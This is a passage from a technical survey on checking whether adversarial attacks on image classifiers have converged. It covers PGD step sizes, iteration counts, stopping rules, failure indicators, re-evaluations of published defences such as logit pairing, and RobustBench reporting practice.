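The number of iterations needed to converge grows roughly in proportion to ε/η. For ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues expect convergence within 100 or 1,000 iterations at a step size of 1, presumably one brightness level. They also cite a case that took a million iterations. They argue that a defender can't justify running a short attack by assuming a weak attacker, because hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 gradients but not 1,000.

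A doubling test on a few images is imprecise. If the attack fools the classifier on none of 100 randomly chosen surviving images when N doubles, it could still do so on up to 3% of all surviving images, at 95% confidence. The same result on 1,000 images lowers this limit to 0.3%.

Two further tests vary the radius ε. The attack's success rate should never drop as ε grows, provided η grows with it. At ε = 0.5 the attack can turn any image into uniform grey, so accuracy above random guessing at that radius means the attack is broken.

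### Why a flat curve is weak evidence

A curve also flattens when the search has stalled. If ε = 8/255 and η is only 0.01/255, twenty iterations can move a pixel by at most 0.2 brightness levels, and forty by at most 0.4. Few images lie that close to a decision boundary, so doubling N changes almost nothing. Comparing Nη, the farthest that N steps can move a pixel, with ε exposes this mistake.

A step size that is too large is harder to spot than one that is too small, because the steps can cover enough distance and the pixels keep changing. In tuning runs by Carmon and colleagues, going from 20 to 60 steps at η = 0.64ε barely changed robust accuracy, but halving the step size lowered it further. On Shafahi's network, accuracy was more than four percentage points higher with steps of 2ε than with steps of ε/10.

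Trying other step sizes doesn't help if the gradients have vanished. On the CIFAR-10 model whose cross-entropy gradients round to zero, all three step sizes gave the same accuracy. Even if accuracy stays flat as N increases, attacks from other starting points may lower it. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, 100 steps barely changed the reported accuracy, but a later attack with 1,000 restarts lowered it by more than four points.

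### A 20-step attack as a test case

The August 2026 study *Geometry Is Not Robustness* uses a flat loss curve as evidence that its attack converged. Its author, Dhairysheel Durgule, trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale clothing images. One had ordinary training and two had adversarial training, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. The average loss levelled off before the end of a 20-step attack with η = 0.25ε, so Durgule concludes that 20 steps were enough.

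The steps added up to 5ε, which is enough to cross the ball. But the levelling-off doesn't rule out a step size that was too large, and an average over 3,000 images can hide the few that were still close to being misclassified. Durgule doesn't report a run with 40 steps, a run with another step size or an AutoAttack result. The two robust networks also trained against the same 20-step attack, with the same relative step size. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a model against the attack it trained on is likely to overstate its robustness, since the model can overfit to that attack.

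These gaps could matter, because on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, increasing the attack from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered measured robust accuracy by 3.9 points. Durgule's figure of 68.24% for the more robust network at ε = 0.2 is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but it may be loose.

Durgule also argues that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, but the evidence compares losses and accuracies at different values of ε. The two adversarially trained networks ended with similar average losses under attacks at ε = 0.1, 0.388 and 0.440, but had robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24% under attacks at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar losses went with similar robustness.

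Durgule prefers to measure the step at which each image is first misclassified, and finds that this clearly separates the two networks at ε = 0.1. That is hard to reconcile with the accuracies. At that radius, about 85% of the correctly classified images on one network and 89% on the other survived the attack, so most images have no such step.

The study also measured the average cosine similarity between successive gradients, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. At the first step, it was 0.76 on the network trained at ε = 0.1 but only 0.20 on the one trained at ε = 0.2. Durgule attributes the lower value to a more varied loss surface. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) average a similar measure over all pairs of steps and interpret low values as a sign of gradient masking. Running Square Attack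 on the second network would help to decide between these explanations.

### The first-order stationarity measure

The height at which the loss levels off differs from image to image, so it cannot show whether a run has finished. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, propose a measure with a known target of zero. If δ is the current change to the image and g the gradient there, the measure is

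c = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩

The first term is the largest value ⟨δ, g⟩ can take in the ball, and the second is its current value. Their difference is another form of the Frank-Wolfe gap G, which is the most the loss could still rise if it were linear.

For two pixels with ε = 0.1 and g = (2, −1), ε‖g‖₁ = 0.3. At δ = (0.1, 0.05), ⟨δ, g⟩ = 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, so c = 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15. All of this comes from the second pixel, which is 0.15 away from the edge its gradient points towards. At δ = (0.1, −0.1), ⟨δ, g⟩ = 0.3 and c = 0, because both pixels are at the edges their gradients point towards.

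This formula ignores the limits on pixel values. A black pixel whose gradient points towards darker values cannot move, but it still adds to c. On MNIST, where most pixels are black or white, it is better to use G and measure each pixel's distance to the end of its actual allowed range.

Wang and colleagues tested the measure, c, with a ten-step attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They sorted the attacked images into 20 groups by c and found that groups with a lower c had lower accuracy and higher loss. On 20 individual images, c fell steadily towards zero, while the losses settled at widely different levels.

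When c is zero, no small allowed move raises the loss to first order, but an adversarial image may still exist. The run may be at a low local maximum with a higher one elsewhere in the ball, or at a minimum, where the gradient is also zero. If the loss is cross-entropy, even the highest point may be an image that the model classifies correctly. If the model's gradients round to zero, c is zero before the attack takes its first step.

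A positive gap does not prove that the run is unfinished. For example, if the loss is −|x − 0.3| for x between −1 and 1, then at x = 0.29 the slope is 1 and the upper edge is 0.71 away, so the gap is 0.71, but the loss can rise by only 0.01. ReLU networks have kinks like the one at x = 0.3. A fixed sign step also tends to leave some gap, which should shrink with a smaller η if the loss is smooth.

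Multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies c by the same constant, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. Dividing c by ε‖g‖₁ removes this dependence. The result lies between 0 and 2, starts at 1 on the original image, and is 0.5 at the first point in the example. It is undefined when the gradient is zero, which is a useful warning.

Li and colleagues show how the measure can catch a problem that accuracy hides. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with TRADES, using identical settings but different random seeds:

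| Network | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network looks like the better of the two under PGD. Li and colleagues plot a training run for an unstable network in which accuracy under PGD fluctuated only slightly from epoch to epoch, but c and the gradient similarity both changed sharply within the same epoch. They take this as a sign of gradient masking, and found that unstable networks also tended to have rugged loss surfaces.

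### Cycles

If a plain PGD run with a fixed step size returns to an image it has already visited, and the model is deterministic, the run will repeat the same sequence forever. This is because the current image determines the gradient, and the gradient determines the next image. More steps cannot find anything new, provided the code has checked the prediction at every iteration.

With η = ε/4 and a start from the original image, a pixel far from black and white can take only nine values, so the number of possible images is finite and the attack must eventually repeat one. That number is extremely large, though, so the attack may not repeat an image within N steps.

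The proof fails if the next image depends on anything besides the current one. With momentum, it also depends on the previous move, so the same image can be followed by a different one. For the proof to hold, two consecutive images would have to repeat, and in MI-FGSM the running total of gradients would have to repeat as well. The proof also fails if the step size changes or if the model is randomized, since a randomized model gives a different gradient each time the attack visits the same image.

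Doldo and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule. Their code stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the current change δ, instead of every image. Hashing all the pixel values requires copying them from the graphics card to the main processor, which is slow. Their faster version multiplies δ by a fixed random vector and hashes the resulting number. Two different images could in principle share a hash, which would stop the run too early. An evaluator can rule this out by saving the image at the match and checking that it returns after the same number of steps.

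In tests on 12 defended models, with η = ε/4 and up to 1,000 iterations per image, each model had the same robust accuracy with and without the rule. The table shows six of these models.

| Model | Median iterations, images that fell | Median iterations, images that survived | Iterations saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R18_ddpm, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 33 | 96.4% |
| WRN-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 3 | 34 | 96.2% |
| Swin-L, ImageNet | 3 | 79 | 91.0% |
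| Carmon, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 442 | 45.8% |
| ViT-B-ConvStem, ImageNet | 3 | 578 | 41.7% |
| Improving_edm, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.7% |

The rule saved less than 2% on the models Improving_edm and Improving_trades, where most surviving images never entered a cycle and hashing made the attack slightly slower. With a limit of 100 iterations, the rule still saved 20% to 60% in several cases.

Three steps of ε/4 cover only 0.75ε, so the median of three iterations means that at least half of these images had an adversarial example well inside the ball. Those images were easy to attack. Robust accuracy depends on the difficult ones, so the median does not show that a short attack is enough.

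Doldo and colleagues also ran seven of the models with a limit of 500 iterations, for a comparison with Auto-PGD. Doubling N from 500 to 1,000 did not change accuracy on the four models that cycled early. It lowered accuracy by 0.01 points on Carmon's network and by 0.09 and 0.08 points on the two models that rarely cycled, so robust accuracy can settle long before the individual runs do.

Cycles also show up in the gradients. Doldo and colleagues plotted a run on Carmon's network that ended up alternating between two images. The cosine similarity between successive gradient signs was then about 0.7, which means that about 85% of the signs stayed the same at each step and 15% flipped, since every entry was +1 or −1. Between gradient signs two steps apart, the similarity was exactly 1.

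A cycle proves that this run is finished, but a smaller step or another starting point may still succeed.

### Final losses across restarts

Restarting the attack shows whether different runs end at equally good points. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts and found no outliers among the final losses. They also found that the loss was lower along the straight line between end points than at the end points themselves.

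If 100,000 attack runs from random starting points around an image all miss a much higher loss maximum, then, at 95% confidence, at most about 0.003% of starting points lead to one. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher maxima could still exist. The usual ten restarts are far weaker evidence, since ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% per run.

The margin loss is more useful than cross-entropy for checking convergence because it shows how close each correctly classified image is to being misclassified. A wide spread in final losses between runs, or a best margin just below zero, is a good reason to run more restarts on that image. A narrow spread suggests convergence only if the final losses are well above those at random points in the perturbation ball. Otherwise, every run may have failed in the same way.

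### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues automated several of these checks. They define six indicators, each computed separately for every image:

- Unavailable gradients: the gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error.
- Unstable predictions: the loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001.
- Silent success: the run found an adversarial example but did not return it.
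- Incomplete optimization: at least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss came in the last ten iterations.
- Transfer failure: the image fools the substitute model used for the attack but not the real one.
- Unconstrained attack failure: the attack fails even with no limit on ε.

The first two indicators are computed on about ten images before the attack, because a full run is pointless if the gradients are unusable. The next three are computed after the attack. The last is for attacks that still fail when the other five show no problem.

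The incomplete-optimization indicator worked well on a defence by Yu and colleagues. The original attack used raw gradients and, on average, still made 17% of its total improvement in the last 10 of its 50 steps. With sign steps and 100 iterations, robust accuracy fell from 77% to 1%.

This indicator has the same weakness as a flat curve. It does not trigger when a run is cycling, because the best loss no longer improves. It also did not trigger on a network trained by defensive distillation, whose zero gradients gave a false robust accuracy of 95%, though two of the other indicators did. A run whose schedule ends with tiny steps will also tend to pass, regardless of what it has found.

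On short runs, by contrast, the indicator fires too easily. Pintor and colleagues report that it fired on every image in a ten-step attack on an ensemble defence. It checks the last ten iterations, which here were the whole attack, so any improvement in the loss would have triggered it. The warning was justified, since 100 steps reduced robust accuracy from 48% to zero, but a window of N/10 iterations for an N-step attack would be more informative.

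The unconstrained test fired on two to ten of the ten images for each of six published robust models, and Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong for Carmon's network, where the test fired on three or four images, because well-tuned gradient attacks by three groups agree to within about a percentage point on that network. The test result is a reason to try another kind of attack. Pintor and colleagues also stress that a model is not proven robust when no indicator fires.

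### Planting an adversarial example

The checks so far look for signs of trouble in a run whose correct result nobody knows. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead build a version of the model that certainly has an adversarial example near each test image:

1. Keep every layer of the model except the last.
2. Sample some points well inside the ball around the image and others on its boundary.
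3. Train a new last layer that puts the inner points in one class and the boundary points in another. Skip the image if the new layer cannot separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the new model. Each boundary point is an adversarial example, so a failure means that the attack is too weak.

The test also includes a random search, which tries about as many points as the attack has steps. If random search does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to be useful. If the new boundary leaves very little room for adversarial examples, the test may be too hard, and even a good attack can fail.

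The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed at a pass mark of 95%. Against a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack found only 4% of the planted examples. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed an error in the handling of the batch-normalization layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found all of the planted examples, and robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. They made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much the extra steps contributed.

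Two flawed evaluations passed. In one, random search already succeeded more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack worked, but its user had given it the model's predicted labels instead of the correct ones, so on some misclassified images the attack corrected the model's mistake.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the original evaluation of this randomized defence passed this test on only 60% of images. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, AutoAttack left 61.8% robust accuracy and a plain 500-step PGD attack left 54.0%. They reduced this to about 11% by averaging gradients over the randomness and attacking a version of the model without the gradient-masking component.

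An early version of their own attack had the opposite fault, a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than ε. They now save the attacked images to disk and use a separate script to test them against the original model and data, a check any evaluator can easily copy.

### Symptoms, causes and next tests

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| One step of ε beats N smaller steps | Reach too short, or a bug | Check that N·η is at least 2ε, then plot the loss for one image |
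| Doubling N makes more images fall | Too few iterations | Keep doubling until accuracy settles |
| Accuracy is flat in N but changes with η | Step too small or too large | Try ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, and combine the results image by image |
| Accuracy is flat in both N and η | Possibly vanished gradients | Count zero gradient entries, then switch to the margin loss or DLR |
| The same image returns | Cycle | Restart, or continue with a smaller η |
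| The stationarity measure stays high | Large steps, kinks or masking | Reduce η, then run Square Attack |
| Final losses differ widely between restarts | Many local maxima of unequal height | Add restarts and target each wrong class |
| Square Attack or random search succeeds where PGD fails | Gradient masking | Change the loss, or attack a smoother substitute model |
| The loss differs when the same image runs twice | Randomized model | Average the gradients and retest successes on fresh draws |
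| The attack misses planted examples | Attack too weak, or test too hard | Make the test easier, and fix the attack if it still fails |

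## How attack settings changed published robust accuracy

Several published defences lost most of their reported robust accuracy when other researchers attacked them with more iterations, a different step size or a different loss. The logit-pairing defences of 2018 are the clearest example, because two groups re-tested them with PGD and changed little more than its settings.

### The logit-pairing defences

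In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed three additions to a network's training loss. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) penalizes the difference between the class scores of a training image and those of an attacked copy. Clean logit pairing (CLP) applies the same penalty to random pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing (LSQ) penalizes large scores. CLP and LSQ need no attacked images, so training with either takes much less computation.

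On ImageNet at ε = 16/255, "Adversarial Logit Pairing" reported 27.9% robust accuracy for ALP, against 3.9% for its version of adversarial training and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. The attacks were targeted, meaning each tried to make the model predict a chosen wrong class. The 27.9% was the lowest accuracy over eight kinds of attack, but none of the eight used more than 10 steps or a step size above 2/255. They could therefore move a pixel value by at most 20/255, or 1.25ε. With a random starting point, about three pixels in eight start too far from a given edge of the ε-ball to reach it.

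*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) used the code and an ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of attack steps from the default of 20 to 100 sharply lowered accuracy, though the paper gives no figure for either setting. Engstrom and colleagues then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. It reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the model predict the chosen wrong class on 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

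At ε = 16/255, the ALP model and an ordinarily trained one both had roughly zero accuracy, but the attack needed more steps to converge on the ALP model. Plots of the loss around test images also showed a bumpier surface for ALP. The training had apparently made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without removing them. A short attack cannot show whether adversarial examples are absent or only harder to find.

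Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. The 27.9% was for an Inception network, while the 0.6% was for the residual network that Engstrom and colleagues attacked. Their attack shows that the released model was not robust, but it does not show how far the 27.9% would have fallen. Nobody outside the original team could measure that without the weights.

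### What larger steps and 10,000 restarts did

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three methods on several datasets. They trained their own CLP and LSQ models because Kannan and colleagues had released none. They searched over step sizes and iteration counts, then added restarts. The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.3. The last row combines ALP with adversarial training.

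| Training | 40 steps of 0.03ε, one run | 200 steps of 0.65ε, one run | 200 steps of 0.65ε, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 62.4 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| LSQ | 70.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| ALP | 96.0 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Adversarial training with ALP | 96.6 | 93.8 | 85.7 |

The first column uses the common MNIST settings, which Kannan and colleagues had also used. Larger steps and more iterations together cut LSQ's accuracy by 31.6 points, and restarts cut it by another 34. The adversarially trained network lost only 7.2 points in total, but its error rate under attack rose from 4.8% to 12.0%.

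Stronger settings also changed the order of the models. With the common settings, adding ALP to adversarial training seemed to gain 1.4 points, whereas under the strongest attack the combined model was 2.3 points worse. Mosbach and colleagues credit ALP alone with an improvement of 1.7 points over adversarial training, but their table gives 0.9, or nine images. (The 1.7 matches a different pair of models, trained on half clean and half attacked images.)

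The attack in the last column uses up to two million gradient computations for each surviving image, compared with 40 in the first column. For some images attacked on the CLP model, only a small share of the 10,000 runs reached a high loss, so an evaluator using ten restarts would probably have missed those adversarial examples.

On CIFAR-10, at the unusually large radius of 16/255, logit squeezing (LSQ) had 27.0% robust accuracy and adversarial training had 16.0% under the common ten-step attack. With 400 steps, double the step size and 100 runs, accuracy fell to 1.7% for LSQ and 6.7% for adversarial training, so the ten-step attack had ranked the less robust defence higher.

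Another experiment partly answers the objection about unreleased models. Kannan and colleagues had also released an ALP network for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The same change of settings lowered this network's accuracy under a targeted attack from 31.8% to 3.6%, while the accuracy of an adversarially trained network fell from 25.5% to 16.3%. So at least two of the released ALP models were far less robust than they appeared under a short attack.

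Mosbach and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from loss values at random nearby points. On MNIST, it reduced accuracy more than PGD with the common settings on every defended model. The adversarially trained model kept 92.9% accuracy under SPSA and 95.2% under PGD. A single PGD run with larger steps and more iterations reduced that model's accuracy to 92.7%, so the poor settings explain SPSA's advantage there, although such a result usually points to gradient masking. An evaluator who sees a gradient-free attack win should retune PGD before concluding that the model masks gradients.

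### Reported figures against AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's wider re-evaluation makes it possible to separate the effects of different settings. They ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models, and for all but one they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The median drop was 3.9 points, but it exceeded 10 points on 13 models and 30 points on eight of them.

Some of the original papers tested only a subset of the images, which accounts for part of the differences. But sampling error would have raised some figures and lowered others, so it cannot explain a drop on 48 of 49 models.

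The table shows the robust accuracy of seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks under successively stronger attacks. "Best fixed" is the lowest of the six fixed-step PGD results with cross-entropy. The untargeted attacks used five runs of 100 iterations, and targeted DLR used one run for each of the nine wrong classes.

| Model | Reported | Best fixed | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
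|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 62.5 | 61.79 | 61.47 | 60.64 | 59.54 | 59.53 |
| Rice | 58 | 56.78 | 56.76 | 55.72 | 53.43 | 53.42 |
| Hendrycks | 57.4 | 57.13 | 57.00 | 56.96 | 54.94 | 54.92 |
| TRADES | 56.43 | 55.21 | 55.08 | 54.04 | 53.10 | 53.08 |
| Mądry | 47.04 | 44.81 | 44.56 | 46.03 | 44.28 | 44.04 |
| Shafahi | 46.19 | 43.63 | 43.30 | 44.56 | 41.64 | 41.47 |
| Wong | 46.06 | 45.90 | 45.60 | 46.64 | 43.22 | 43.21 |

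Robust accuracy for Carmon's network drops by 2.97 points in total. Replacing the best fixed step with Auto-PGD's schedule, while keeping cross-entropy, accounts for 0.32 points, and changing to targeted DLR accounts for 1.93. On Rice's network, the schedule accounts for 0.02 points and targeted DLR for 3.33.

Averaged over the seven networks, the total drop of 3.42 points divides as follows:

- 1.20 points between the reported figure and the best fixed step
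- 0.21 points from Auto-PGD's schedule
- 1.95 points from the change to targeted DLR
- 0.07 points from the other attacks in AutoAttack

On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the step-size schedule accounted for about 6% of the correction to robust accuracy. An evaluator who had tuned the step size η perfectly but kept the cross-entropy loss would still have overstated robust accuracy by about two percentage points.

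The untargeted DLR column shows that the targets matter more than the loss formula. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR strengthened the attack on four networks and weakened it on three, and the average change was close to zero. Targeting each wrong class in turn then lowered accuracy on all seven, by 2.06 points on average. The targeted attack also used 900 iterations instead of 500, but restarts lower accuracy so little on such networks that the extra iterations probably explain only a small part of the difference.

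The gap between the reported figure and the best fixed step is harder to interpret, because the original evaluations used different code, different numbers of iterations and sometimes different images. Rice's 58% also seems to be rounded. On Mądry's network, the number of iterations probably explains most of the gap, because the WITCHcraft experiments measured the same 47.04% with 20 steps and less with 100. On Shafahi's network, the step size alone could explain the gap, since the six fixed-step results ranged from 43.63% to 48.83%.

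This comparison depends on the number of runs behind each figure. Croce and Hein's main table lists 57.00% for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy on Rice's network, from the single run that AutoAttack uses. Comparing that with the fixed-step 56.78%, which used five runs, would make Auto-PGD look weaker than a fixed step. With five runs each, the two attacks are practically equal.

A few original evaluations were stronger than any fixed-step attack in the comparison. Qin and colleagues reported 52.81% robust accuracy for their network using a PGD variant with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, or up to 36,000 iterations per image. The best fixed-step attack with cross-entropy left 55.47%, and AutoAttack left 52.84%. This was the only model for which AutoAttack did not lower the published figure. A careful evaluation could therefore match AutoAttack's result, but with much more computation.

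### Models on which the settings interact

Gradient masking can make the step size matter as much as the loss function. The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of Wang and Zhang's second network under plain PGD. They had reported 66.9%.

| Step size | Cross-entropy | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| ε/10 | 69.63 | 54.84 |
| ε/4 | 69.10 | 49.01 |
| 2ε | 61.03 | 35.15 |

Changing the step size moves the result by 19.7 points with DLR and 8.6 with cross-entropy, so the points attributed to each change depend on the order. Changing the loss first attributes 14.8 points to the loss and 19.7 to the step size. Changing the step size first attributes 25.9 points to the loss and 8.6 to the step size. Neither split is more correct, because each change makes the other more effective. On Carmon's network the order hardly matters, so the division above is reasonably safe for ordinary models but not for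 masked ones.

Even the best combination in the table was still too weak, since AutoAttack left 26.93%.

Pang and colleagues published an adversarially trained network in 2020 with a reported robust accuracy of 55.0%. Six fixed-step attacks using cross-entropy loss all left its accuracy between 56.01% and 56.22%. An evaluator would have seen stable results across step sizes and concluded that the reported figure was sound. But Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced accuracy to 44.56%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 43.48%.

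### Cases from 2024 to 2026

Recent disputes have often involved randomized defences, for which every attack setting takes more computation to test. The "ensemble everything everywhere" defence classifies several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. Zhang and colleagues added changes to the attack one at a time and tested 100 images per dataset. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

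| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Attacking a version that averages the layers | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More steps, more averaging and the margin loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Plain PGD lowered robust accuracy by 7.8 and 13.3 points more than AutoAttack did, and Zhang and colleagues think its long run worked better against the randomness. AutoAttack computes more than 500 gradients per image but divides them into runs of 100. The two attacks also use different losses and step sizes, so the number of steps may not explain the whole gap.

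Adding steps helped the attack much less once the gradients were usable. Zhang and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on the simplified version of the model, averaging 100 gradients at every step. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 lowered accuracy from 15.3% to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.0% to 15.9% on CIFAR-100. Both changes are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

Purification defences raise similar problems. They add noise to an image, then remove it with a generative model, often a diffusion model, before classification. Each gradient has to pass through the whole cleaning process, which takes so much computation that researchers have a strong incentive to run short attacks. *ADBM* (2024) nevertheless argues for 200 steps with 20 gradients per step. Under that attack, the number of cleaning steps had no significant effect on the robustness of DiffPure, a well-known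 purification defence. *ADBM* therefore suggests that extra cleaning steps may only complicate the attack, and that an attack with enough computation can overcome this.

Attack settings still vary widely between evaluations. *MANI-Pure* (2025) uses 10 PGD steps with 10 gradients each, or 100 gradients per image, while *ADBM* uses 4,000. On CIFAR-10, its 10 steps of 0.007 can move a pixel by up to 2.2ε, which is enough to cross the L-infinity ball. The paper also lists L2 attacks with a radius of 0.5 and gives the same step size for all attacks unless it states otherwise. Ten L2 steps of 0.007 would cover at most a seventh of that radius. This would affect only L2 results from PGD, if there are any, because AutoAttack sets its own step sizes. *NADD* (2026) uses 200 steps on CIFAR-10 but 20 on ImageNet, and tests 512 images, which gives a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points.

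The scoring rule can matter as much as the attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) ran 100 PGD steps at ε = 8/255 against a purification defence and scored the same run in three ways. Average accuracy over iterations 50 to 100 was 28.1%, accuracy at the most damaging iteration was 21.9%, and the worst-case estimate was 14.1%. The worst-case estimate presumably counts an image as fooled if the model misclassified it at any iteration. On a randomized model, that rule also counts chance errors, so 14.1% may be too low. The last two figures correspond to 14 and 9 images out of 64, which suggests a very small test set.

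Step size also reversed a conclusion about non-image data in 2026. Rajhans and Khawarey found that PGD was weaker than a single FGSM step, but this was no longer true when they used larger steps.

### How RobustBench fixes the settings

The RobustBench leaderboard fixes most of these settings, so people who propose a defence don't choose them. Croce and colleagues set the radius at 8/255 for L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 4/255 on ImageNet, and 0.5 for L2 attacks on the CIFAR datasets. AutoAttack fixes the losses, target classes, step-size rule and number of iterations. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues still described fixed radii with AutoAttack as the standard.

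The maintainers evaluate each model independently of its authors. A new entry needs a public paper and the trained weights, which the authors may share privately. The maintainers can temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark its result as unverified and may remove it later. Under these rules, the ImageNet figure for ALP could have appeared only as an unverified entry.

Fixed settings can still be too weak for a particular model. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added this check because of a network by Xiao and colleagues that had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered that figure to 18.50%, and running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%.

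RobustBench also invites stronger attacks and attacks designed for a particular defence. If one of them beats AutoAttack, the leaderboard shows the lower robust accuracy in a separate column. Many groups have attacked Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, and in 2021 the best and third-best results differed by only 0.07 points, which is better evidence of the network's robust accuracy than any single run.

The leaderboard excludes randomized models, models whose gradients are generally zero, and models that solve an optimization problem while classifying. Croce and colleagues see no reliable standard attack for such models. These exclusions keep the rankings meaningful, but they leave out the ensemble defence and typical diffusion-based purification, whose authors still choose their own attack settings.

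### What a paper has to state

Another group can check a robust accuracy figure if they can attack the same model on the same images and tell whether their result is comparable. The table lists the details they need, along with cases where a missing or unusual detail made a figure hard to interpret.

| Detail | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The trained weights and all preprocessing | Without the weights, nobody could re-test the 27.9% for ALP |
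| Which images, how many, and accuracy before the attack | Small subsets can shift a result by several points |
| The norm, the radius and the pixel scale | Mosbach and colleagues write ε = 76.5 for the radius that others call 0.3 |
| The loss, and the target classes if any | Targeting each wrong class lowered seven networks by about two points |
| Step size, schedule, momentum, starting point, iterations and total runs | These settings took LSQ from 70.6% to 5.0% |
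| Which iterates count, and how the paper combines runs | One run gave 28.1%, 21.9% or 14.1% |
| Gradients per step and repeated predictions, if the model is randomized | A single wrong prediction may be chance |
| The attack library, its version and any changes | Wang's AutoAttack results omit FAB and use 40 steps |

Giving η as a fraction of ε avoids confusion about the pixel scale. The total number of runs is clearer than the number of restarts. For targeted attacks, the paper should also say whether it reports accuracy or the rate at which the attack forces the target class. Engstrom and colleagues reported both, with 0.6% accuracy and a 98.6% success rate for the attack. The remaining 0.8% of images ended in some other wrong class.

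A complete description of the attack settings can be short, as in this invented example: "We attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with untargeted PGD under an L-infinity bound of ε = 8/255, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The attack used a margin loss and sign steps of 0.25ε, without momentum. We ran it five times on each image, for 100 iterations per run, from uniform random starts, and counted an image as robust only if the model classified every iterate of every run correctly."

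*MemLoss* (2025) gives the radius, a step size of 0.01, 40 steps and five restarts, and cites the protocol it follows. With more computation, it reports robust accuracy of 52.10% at both 500 and 1,000 steps, and 51.86% with ten restarts of a 40-step attack. These extra figures are useful to anyone trying to reproduce the result. *MemLoss* goes too far in treating them as evidence that the model has no gradient masking, because accuracy can also level off when the attack has stalled.

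Rajhans and Khawarey's July 2026 paper describes its FGSM evaluation inconsistently. It gives two average accuracies under FGSM for the same phishing classifier, 0.610 and 0.677. According to a note, the lower value comes from a sample of 300 and the higher one from the full test set, but according to the description of the experiments, FGSM always used the full test set. A reader can't tell which is correct.

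Authors should also publish the attacked images, so that other groups can run a separate check like the one Zhang and colleagues use.
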